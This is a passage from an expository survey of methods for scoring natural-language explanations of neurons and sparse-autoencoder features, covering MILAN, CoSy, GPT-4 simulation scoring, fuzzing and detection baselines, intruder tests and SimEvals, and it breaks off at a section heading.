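When the test neurons came from a different kind of architecture, dataset or task than the training neurons, scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.35.

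MILAN agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other, but this doesn't make it better than people at the task. Its labels average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators, and short, common phrases are probably near the middle of what people write. In the same way, the average of several guesses is usually closer to each guess than the guesses are to one another. If the program scored each label against the closest of the three human descriptions, that would raise the figures further.

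The low agreement between annotators also shows that a neuron can have several reasonable descriptions. For one ResNet neuron, annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be fair summaries of the same 15 pictures, but only the second suggests that the neuron would respond to a pencil.

A good BERTScore shows that the speaker model has learned to describe pictures roughly as the annotators do, but it is weak evidence about the neuron. In a random sample of labels, one neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines" got the label "Diagonal lines", which is similar in wording but wrong. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object that such comparisons mainly test whether a label fits the most activating images, which may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour. Hernandez and colleagues present the scores as a sanity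 check on the learned models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

### How the speaker model produces wrong labels

MILAN never tests a description on the neuron, so it has no way to catch a mistake in p(d | E). One AlexNet neuron responded to a mixture of things, including brass instruments, and MILAN labelled it "Noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues attribute such errors to visual concepts that are new to the model. Subtracting log p(d) can make them worse, because it raises a rare phrase's score by the same amount whether the phrase is true or false.

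Gaps in the training data also cause vague labels. One neuron in an image generator responded to what an annotator called "sea life", but MILAN's label was "Similar color patterns". If the speaker model has no good specific phrase for a set of images, a phrase that fits almost any set can score highest, and a weight of 0.2 is often too small to prevent this.

Some labels describe what surrounds the marked region. In one case the marked regions showed the crowd at a sports event and the label was "Athletes". This probably happens because the captioning network's features come from an image classifier whose deeper layers combine information from a wide area, and because Hernandez and colleagues wanted the network to attend mostly, but not exclusively, to the marked region.

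### What the annotators could not supply

A model that imitated the annotators perfectly would still share their limits. If most crowd workers write "dog" for every breed, a neuron that responds to only one breed will probably be labelled "dog" too. The annotators used about 4,600 different words, and MILAN's labels for held-out neurons used about 1,000.

The instructions also encouraged workers to list what the regions contained rather than guess what the neuron responds to. Workers were asked to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" and warned that the regions might show several different things. They also saw no images that failed to activate the neuron, so they could see grass near animals but could not know that grass alone would leave the neuron inactive.

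Some neurons respond to the absence of a feature, so the feature appears in none of their top images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a small network to report whether a picture contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" responds most to red and blue pixels, and nothing in its top examples indicates that green matters. To test for the same effect in ImageNet classifiers, they took the 100 images that activated each neuron most and pasted in a patch of the kind that activated it least. In the classifier VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. Some neurons that responded to one dog breed were suppressed by features of a similar breed. A speaker model that receives only the top images has no evidence of this suppression.

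### Removing neurons by their labels

Hernandez and colleagues argue that the final test of a labelling tool is whether people can act on its labels. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images of ten kinds of object, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. In the test images, the written name was random and usually wrong. The classifier's accuracy on these was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

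MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues deleted these 300 in order, starting with those that mattered least to the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Deleting the first 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of description, raised it by less than one point.

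So the labels carried information about which neurons responded to text. But the result doesn't require most of them to be right, since the gain came from removing 13 neurons and is little evidence about the other 287. Hernandez and colleagues also conclude from the count of 300 that the classifier had devoted substantial capacity to text, and that conclusion depends on the labels being right. They also chose the number 13 by looking at accuracy on the misleading images. A stopping rule that did not use those images removed 8 neurons and raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

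They also used MILAN to look for neurons that respond to faces, and inspected by hand every neuron whose label mentioned a face or part of one. They found 213 face neurons in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet and 142 in networks trained on a version with blurred faces. Inspection can remove neurons that MILAN wrongly labelled as responding to faces, but the counts still miss any face neurons that it labelled as something else.

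### Speakers trained on general data

Some later work trained a different speaker model on the same dataset. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) connected image features to a pretrained language model and trained the connection on MILANNOTATIONS. The average BERTScore rose only from 0.362 to 0.382, and an existing captioning method trained on the same data reached 0.381.

Most of the newer methods need no descriptions of neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, the image–text matching model, to find the words that best fit a neuron's activations. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) combines pretrained models in a method called Describe-and-Dissect. One model captions the images that activate a neuron most, along with crops from them, and a language model condenses the captions into a label. These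 methods still rely on how people describe images, but their models learned this from large general collections of captions and text instead of 60,000 descriptions written for the purpose.

The choice of model still affects the labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeatedly resampled the images used to label neurons in one network and found that CLIP-Dissect's labels tend to be more abstract than Network Dissection's.

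By 2026, researchers could prompt a general model to act as the speaker. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a model up to five top examples and asks it to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". A second prompt checks the answer against held-out examples and random ones. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the idea to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. Gemini 3.0 Pro receives the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, so it can also describe what suppresses the neuron. Images generated from the descriptions of what excites each neuron drove more than 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 10% for randomly chosen images.

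Unlike MILAN, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the neuron's response to choose the label, so it can reject a plausible phrase if the neuron doesn't respond to it. The program starts with ten ImageNet class names and their scores. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the updated scores to propose another concept, for ten proposals in all. For one neuron, early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons, and the rest kept one of the original class names.

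### Testing a label on the neuron

Kopf and colleagues' CoSy benchmark applies a similar idea to labels from any method. An image generator makes images from the label, and the program compares the neuron's activations on these with those on ordinary control images. The main score, AUC, is the share of pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image activates the neuron more, so 0.5 is chance. For output neurons, whose correct label is known, true labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49.

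In six networks, MILAN's labels scored between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage on this test because it picks the dataset label with the highest AUC.

The image generator acts as a listener model here, because it interprets the label in place of a person. Kopf and colleagues think the generator probably accounts for much of MILAN's low score, since it struggles to draw labels such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". They add that people should be able to understand a good explanation anyway. That is a fair criticism of "nothing", but people easily understand "white areas".

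CoSy is also poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats, pictures generated from "black cat" will activate it just as well as pictures generated from "cat". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures for this kind of fault. They randomly removed half of the images counted as matching a correct label, or doubled the number by adding wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. Neither of CoSy's two measures passed both tests, and only five of the 18 did, including the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept.

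LINE's results show that a label can produce pictures that activate a neuron very reliably and still account for little of the neuron's activity on ordinary images. LINE's average AUC on CoSy is 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. But LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, and LINE's score falls when it searches with a different one, though it stays ahead of the other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test without generated images, in which a model rates how well the label fits each image in a dataset and the test correlates these ratings with the neuron's activations. LINE still came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect.

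Human raters can miss this too if they see only the top images. When Bai and colleagues showed people the ten most activating images, Describe-and-Dissect got an average rating above 4.1, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and less than 3.3 for MILAN. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead asked people which images contained the labelled concept. They sampled images to estimate the correlation across the whole dataset. MILAN was excluded from this stage because it scored lowest of eight methods in an automated screening. On ResNet-50, using only the human ratings, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.158 and CLIP-Dissect 0.150, a difference well within the margin of error. The best method, Linear Explanations, scored 0.178 even though it chose single concepts from a fixed list. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that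 it won because it was the only one fitted to the full range of activations.

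## Scoring descriptions of neurons with a simulated reader

CoSy needs an image generator to test a label. Neurons in language models respond to text, which allows a more direct test. A program gives the description to another language model, the simulator, which predicts where the neuron will be active. The simulator is a listener model whose belief is about the neuron's activity, and the description scores well if that belief is accurate.

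Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to simulate the neurons:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most, along with the activations, and ask for a short description.
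3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some test excerpts, and have it predict the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two. If a is the real activation on a token, p the prediction, and ā and p̄ their averages over all tokens in the test excerpts, then

r = sum of (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[sum of (a − ā)² × sum of (p − p̄)²]

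The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the result, so the predictions don't have to match the size of the neuron's activations.

Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, adjusting each combination to raise its score. In one layer, this gave an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Some of that gain could come from fitting the combinations to whatever GPT-4 tends to predict.

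### Comparing the simulator with people

A simulator might understand a description in a way that people don't. In the extreme case, the explainer could write in a code that only the simulator understands. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their class notes on the work, *Automated Interpretability*, that the OpenAI team checked for this by asking people which descriptions they preferred, and that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. They also report that larger models made better simulators but that none had reached human performance.

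The preference result makes a hidden code unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the score measures what people learn from a description, because someone can prefer the better of two descriptions and still predict the neuron's activity badly from either.

Contractors also wrote descriptions, and OpenAI found GPT-4's worse than theirs. The simulator probably supplied the scores for this comparison. If so, GPT-4 did not favour its own descriptions when scoring, unlike Qwen3 in the number-guessing game.

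Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which does not depend on how people read. A program replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's output changes. A score of 1 means the output stays the same, and 0 means the simulated values do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

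### What a high score leaves open

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still score well. Suppose the test excerpts contain 100 tokens, including five cases of "don't stop" or "won't stop" that all activate the feature equally, and no other "stop". A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" gets a perfect correlation of 1. If one other of the 100 tokens is a "stop" on which the feature stays inactive, the correlation is still 0.91. With five such tokens, it is 0.69.

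Such counterexamples rarely appear in the usual test excerpts. Bills and colleagues used five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

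Huang and colleagues therefore looked for counterexamples. They took 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, and had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The neuron was active on 64% of these. They also collected text that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that it fitted the description in 50% of cases. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, for "color-related words", was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

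The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, even though GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from only the strongest examples. Weak activity on unrelated text would lower the second figure without making the description wrong about those examples. Missing "Thursday" is still a clear error. Among the 300 neurons, the original score did not predict accuracy on the new test (correlation −0.1), but all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

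Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way their descriptions suggest. Suppose some neurons carry information about years. If researchers replace their values during "The year after 2023 is" with their values from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. For several concepts, the researchers ranked neurons by the score of the relevant description and replaced the values of the highest-ranked ones. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as replacing randomly chosen neurons. Only descriptions of numbers did better than chance. Replacing neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the concept's words had much larger effects, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but ranking by description score had missed them.

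A description of when a neuron is active doesn't necessarily explain what the neuron does. OpenAI had acknowledged this, noting that a neuron active on full stops might help to predict a capital letter or might count sentences. People who want to change a model's behaviour by editing its neurons need to know which function a neuron has, but they can't learn this from the simulation score.

The descriptions can also be ambiguous. One of GPT-4's was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which might or might not include question marks. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". The simulator's prediction depends on how it interprets the description, so the score applies only to that interpretation, which may differ from how people would read the same words.

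### Sparse-autoencoder features, detection and fuzzing

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no short description will fit them. Researchers now more often describe features that they extract with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector as a sum of fixed directions:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, b is a constant vector, and the coefficients f depend on the input. The directions far outnumber the vector's entries, but training keeps most of the coefficients at zero for any one input. A feature is one of these directions, and its coefficient is its activation. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found features much more interpretable than neurons, even after zeroing all but the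 neurons' largest activations.

Predicting a number for every token of every excerpt is slow when there are millions of features, and two simpler tests have become common. In detection, the scoring model reads the description and an excerpt, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the description. According to *Open Source Automated Interpretability*, EleutherAI's account of these tests, detection also works with smaller and faster models than simulation does.

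The usual measure for such yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the reader's accuracy on excerpts where the feature is active and its accuracy on excerpts where it isn't. A reader that always answers "no" therefore scores 0.5, however rare the feature is.

Balanced accuracy needs examples where the feature is active and examples where it is inactive, and the active ones have to cover everything the feature responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. If the test excerpts are chosen at random, they will probably include neither. A description that mentions only Socrates then gets a perfect score, because the correct answer is always "no".

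Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a feature responds. Zhang and Wang propose asking the scoring model to rank three excerpts that have low, medium and high activation. They tried this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium cases. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting the activation on a ten-step scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests for at most 22. The yes-or-no tests were bound to do badly here, because both descriptions are the same about when the feature is active.

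### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) left out the description and compared how well people and language models could find an intruder, the one short excerpt in five that did not activate a given feature. The other four activated it to a similar degree. Paulo and Belrose marked the activating tokens in those four and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

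People were right 65% of the time, averaged over 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 78% of the time on the excerpts that activated the features most strongly. The features that were easier for people were mostly easier for Claude Sonnet 3.5 too, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its accuracy and theirs. But people mostly did better than Claude, so the features were more interpretable to them than Claude's results suggested. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that language models don't rely on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

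The people tested were the researchers themselves, who know how such features tend to behave. They also saw 10 to 20 items for each feature, mixed in with items for other features, so they could have remembered earlier examples, while the model judged each item with no memory of the others. Both differences favour the humans, and crowd workers might not have beaten Claude.

The larger models also agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with people. Correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 among Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ 32B, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude, and from 0.77 to 0.84 between these models and the human results. The human correlations were based on far fewer items, and the resulting noise alone could explain the gap. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people correlated with each other at 0.87, while Claude correlated with one of them at 0.86 and with the other at 0.69. A comparison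 with only one of these people could have made Claude look either as good as a person or clearly worse, depending on which one was used.

### Replacing viewers with an image-similarity model

Vision researchers have a much larger set of human results to compare with. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit in an image network and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. The study collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people per unit.

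People were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The new images were the most and least activating ones available, which made the task as easy as possible. People did much worse with less extreme images.

The study cost at least $12,000, which makes it hard to repeat for every new network. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a program, an approach they call in-silico psychophysics. The program uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two pictures look, and picks whichever new image is closest to any of the nine strongly activating ones. They tested how well the program predicted people's choices for units in ResNet50. On a scale where 0.5 is chance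 and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers and was weaker in later ones. Klindt and colleagues called this a good first proxy and limited the rest of their analysis of the network to an early layer.

A better similarity model made a large difference. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, which its developers had fine-tuned on people's judgments of which pictures look alike. For each of the two new images, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strongly activating images than to the weakly activating ones. It then converts the difference between the two results into a probability of answering correctly. A unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 trials. The researchers set the method's only adjustable parameter using 5% of the human data.

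The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across individual units. The human figures are noisy because each unit had only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82. Averaged over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

They also made predictions before collecting new human data. In each of two networks, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random ones. This is the strongest human check of any method in this section, because the program had to predict results for units that nobody had tested. The correlation on the new units was 0.85, but this is partly because comparing extremes raises a correlation.

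The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. Only nine of these networks had human results, including the two used in the new experiment, so the finding depends on the similarity model working equally well on the other 826.

Both programs replace a person who compares pictures, and neither reads a description, so their success is little evidence about whether a language model understands words as people do. Automatic measures also do not always work this well. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic quality scores for explanations with people's performance in psychophysical experiments, and found that the scores did not reflect what mattered to people.

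### Scoring well without reading the description

In each of these tests, a reader may get some items right without the description. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, accounts for this by measuring an explanation's usefulness to people as their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. For a model, the equivalent of accuracy without the explanation is the explanation-free baseline, the score it can reach on the same items without reading the explanation.

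*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) calculated such baselines for fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The main sample covers 500 random features from GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The scoring models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignores the description and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the middle token of the excerpt is marked, reached 0.979.

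The rule works because of how the software prepared the excerpts. It cut a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which therefore nearly always fell on the ninth token. In excerpts where the feature was active, the software marked every token with at least 30% of the strongest activation, including the ninth. In the other excerpts, it chose which tokens to mark with a random-number generator that it reset each time, so the marks fell in the same places in all of these excerpts, and almost never on the ninth token.

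The number of marks gives the answer away too. Excerpts where the feature is active have 1.9 marks on average, and the others have 3.6. A second set of runs, on features from Gemma-2-2B, used longer windows that were not centred on the strongest activation. There the middle token is of little use, but the number of marks still works:

| Fuzzing runs | Language models | Middle token marked | Number of marks |
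|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.838 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.794 | 0.552 | 0.981 |

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code and infer which version had been in use. A wrong guess would affect only where the marks fall in the excerpts without activity. If those marks fell at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its score of 0.969 wouldn't change.

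Chen also proves a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Suppose a rule answers "yes" on a share q₊ of the excerpts with activity and a share q₋ of those without. Its balanced accuracy is then ½(1 + q₊ − q₋). If the rule uses only the marks, then by definition the difference between q₊ and q₋ can't be larger than the total variation distance (TV) between the marks on the two kinds of excerpt. Therefore

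balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

A score of 0.979 requires a distance of at least 0.958, so the two kinds of excerpt have almost completely different marks. If the marks followed the same distribution in both, every rule of this sort would score exactly 0.5. Copying the marks for each inactive excerpt from a randomly chosen active one would make the distributions match. Chen derived this remedy but did not test it.

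The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's program for these tests, has a similar problem. It no longer centres the excerpts by default, but it marks the same position in every excerpt where the neuron is inactive. A reader that answers "yes" whenever that position is unmarked scores 0.978. Detection avoids the problem because it uses no marks.

The simulation scores of Bills and colleagues have a different weakness. A simulator can get much of its score by recognising which excerpts are about the right topic, without predicting which words activate the neuron. Their files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first, and predicting activity on every token of those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it can't have exploited it. Comparing tokens only within the same excerpt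 removes the advantage of recognising the topic. GPT-4's correlation is then still 0.143, so it had learned a little about individual words from the descriptions.

This doesn't prove that the language models used the marks. In the GPT-2 runs for another 50 features, Chen found 16 excerpts per model for which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each model got at least 14 of the 16 right, so they rarely followed the rule. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks also works well.

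A model trained on such excerpts can learn to predict activations without the description. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same network trained with blank descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that.

### Natural text and shuffled descriptions

To find out whether a simulator can do well without these cues, Chen built a new test from ordinary web text. For each of 49 features, it uses five 64-token excerpts in which the feature is active at a randomly chosen position, and five random excerpts. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. As a control, Jev also made predictions from shuffled descriptions, meaning that each feature got the description of another. Here are the average correlations with the real activations:

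| Source of the predictions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct description | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each excerpt | 0.166 |

The shuffled control gives the simulator the wrong descriptions but keeps everything else the same, including the excerpts, the instructions and the general style of a description. Jev's score fell almost to zero under this control, so nearly all of its 0.331 came from reading the right description. If Jev had merely been good at guessing which words tend to activate features, it would have scored nearly as well with the wrong ones. The baselines in the last two rows have a deliberate advantage over the simulators, because they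 use the real activations. Jev beats both, while Llama 3.1 8B does not clearly beat the baseline that uses the best position for each feature.

Jev's score for the same 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts. Removing the position cue does not alone explain the drop to 0.331, because the new excerpts are also longer and a larger share of them have no activity. But the drop means that we can't learn much about a description from the size of its score unless we know the baseline.

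Chen did not find that the cue harms the ranking of features by how well they are described. The ranking on the centred excerpts had a correlation of 0.732 with the ranking on natural text and 0.512 with the scores from simply predicting the middle token. Before running the analysis, Chen had decided to count it as harm only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. This criterion is so demanding that a moderate distortion of the rankings could have gone unnoticed. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it was met only once the position of the peak made up about 60% of the mixture.

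### How much the settings change the scores

Rankings also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions.

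For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score under one setting barely predicts its score under another. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
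|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores are stable when only the wording changes, as they should be, but they become unreliable with a new draw of examples from the same texts. The ten features that scored best on either measure in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would, so anyone who picks the top ten for closer study is choosing largely by luck. The average score over all features doesn't show this because it hardly changes. On Pythia, for instance, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts.

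A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the features are all about equally easy to describe, so small amounts of noise reorder them. Rankings may not always be this unstable. When Chen split each feature's excerpts into two halves, the agreement between halves implied a ceiling of around 0.9 on the correlations between rankings, so those rankings were far more stable than the ones here. However, Chen used a different simulator and only 49 features, and kept the descriptions fixed.

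The settings matter most when researchers compare types of sparse autoencoder, which they often do using these scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for every measure and both models, the four settings together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59%, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A difference between two published averages could therefore easily come from the procedure.

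Consistent scores across rewordings of a description would not be enough on their own. A rule that counts the marks in a fuzzing excerpt gives the same score for every rewording because it never uses the description.

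## Testing explanations on simulated users

A neuron description only has to predict one neuron's activity. Researchers test explanations of a whole system's decisions similarly, by checking whether the explanations help a reader predict what the system will do. This property is called simulatability.

Suppose a classifier sorts short biographies by profession. An explanation lists the words that count most towards each answer, and "teeth" counts strongly towards "dentist". A reader studies this list and some biographies with the classifier's answers, then predicts its answers for 20 new biographies. One describes a surgeon who rebuilds jaws and teeth. The classifier labels it "dentist", and a reader who understood the explanation can predict this mistake. If this reader predicts 15 of the 20 answers correctly and a similar reader without the explanation predicts 12, the explanation improved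 accuracy by 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

The 20 new biographies come without explanations, because an explanation of a particular answer often reveals that answer. The choice of biographies also affects the score. If the classifier is right about 18 of them, a reader who ignores the explanation and works out each person's real profession will score 0.90. If it is right about only ten, the same strategy will score 0.50.

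A human study needs participants for every explanation method it compares, so researchers have tried to simulate the participants. Each simulated participant is a listener model that predicts the system's next answer.

### A trained agent in the participant's place

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called SimEvals. Researchers turn the questions of a planned study into examples, each containing the correct answer and the information a participant would see. For each explanation method, they train a separate machine-learning model, called an agent, on some of these examples and measure its accuracy on the rest.

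The team tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the agent predicts a classifier's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it predicts whether the output will rise if one input feature increases. In the third task, it must detect whether the classifier's training data was faulty because someone had filled in missing ages with the average age.

Human results for forward simulation came from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. For each of the other two tasks, Chen, Johnson and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 per explanation setting. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

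The explanations came from standard methods. LIME approximates the classifier around one case with a simpler model, SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features, and Anchors gives a rule. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The table gives accuracy for agents that had 1,000 training examples or, for faulty data, 1,000 data points in each example.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
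|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
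| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| Faulty data | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| Faulty data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Faulty data | None (output only) | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

Where the agents showed a large gap between explanation methods, people did too. LIME was clearly best for counterfactual reasoning, and SHAP and GAM were clearly better than LIME for finding faulty data. Small gaps between methods did not reliably predict the human results. In counterfactual reasoning, the agents did better with SHAP than with GAM, and better with GAM than with no explanation. People showed the opposite order, but none of these human differences was statistically significant. In forward simulation, the order was the same for agents and people, but the margins of error for people overlapped.

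LIME's perfect score in forward simulation also calls for caution, because the agent may only have learned to add up LIME's weights. The agent received the explanation of the same output it had to predict, and the weights in that explanation approximate the output.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to include in a human study, but say it should not replace the study. The agent's accuracy measures whether an explanation contains the information needed for the task, but doesn't account for the biases and misunderstandings that affect people. With LIME, for example, the agent reached 92.9% accuracy on counterfactual reasoning after only four training examples, while many but not all of the crowd workers learned to use the same explanations.

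People can also misread an explanation because of intuitions that an agent doesn't have. A positive SHAP score for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, but people can easily read it that way. This might be why people with SHAP scored 41.4%, which is worse than guessing if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

SimEvals helped the team choose both the explanations and the number of data points to show people. The agents did badly at finding faulty data when each example had ten data points or fewer, so the team showed people 1,000 points at a time, as scatter plots.

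### Language models as participants

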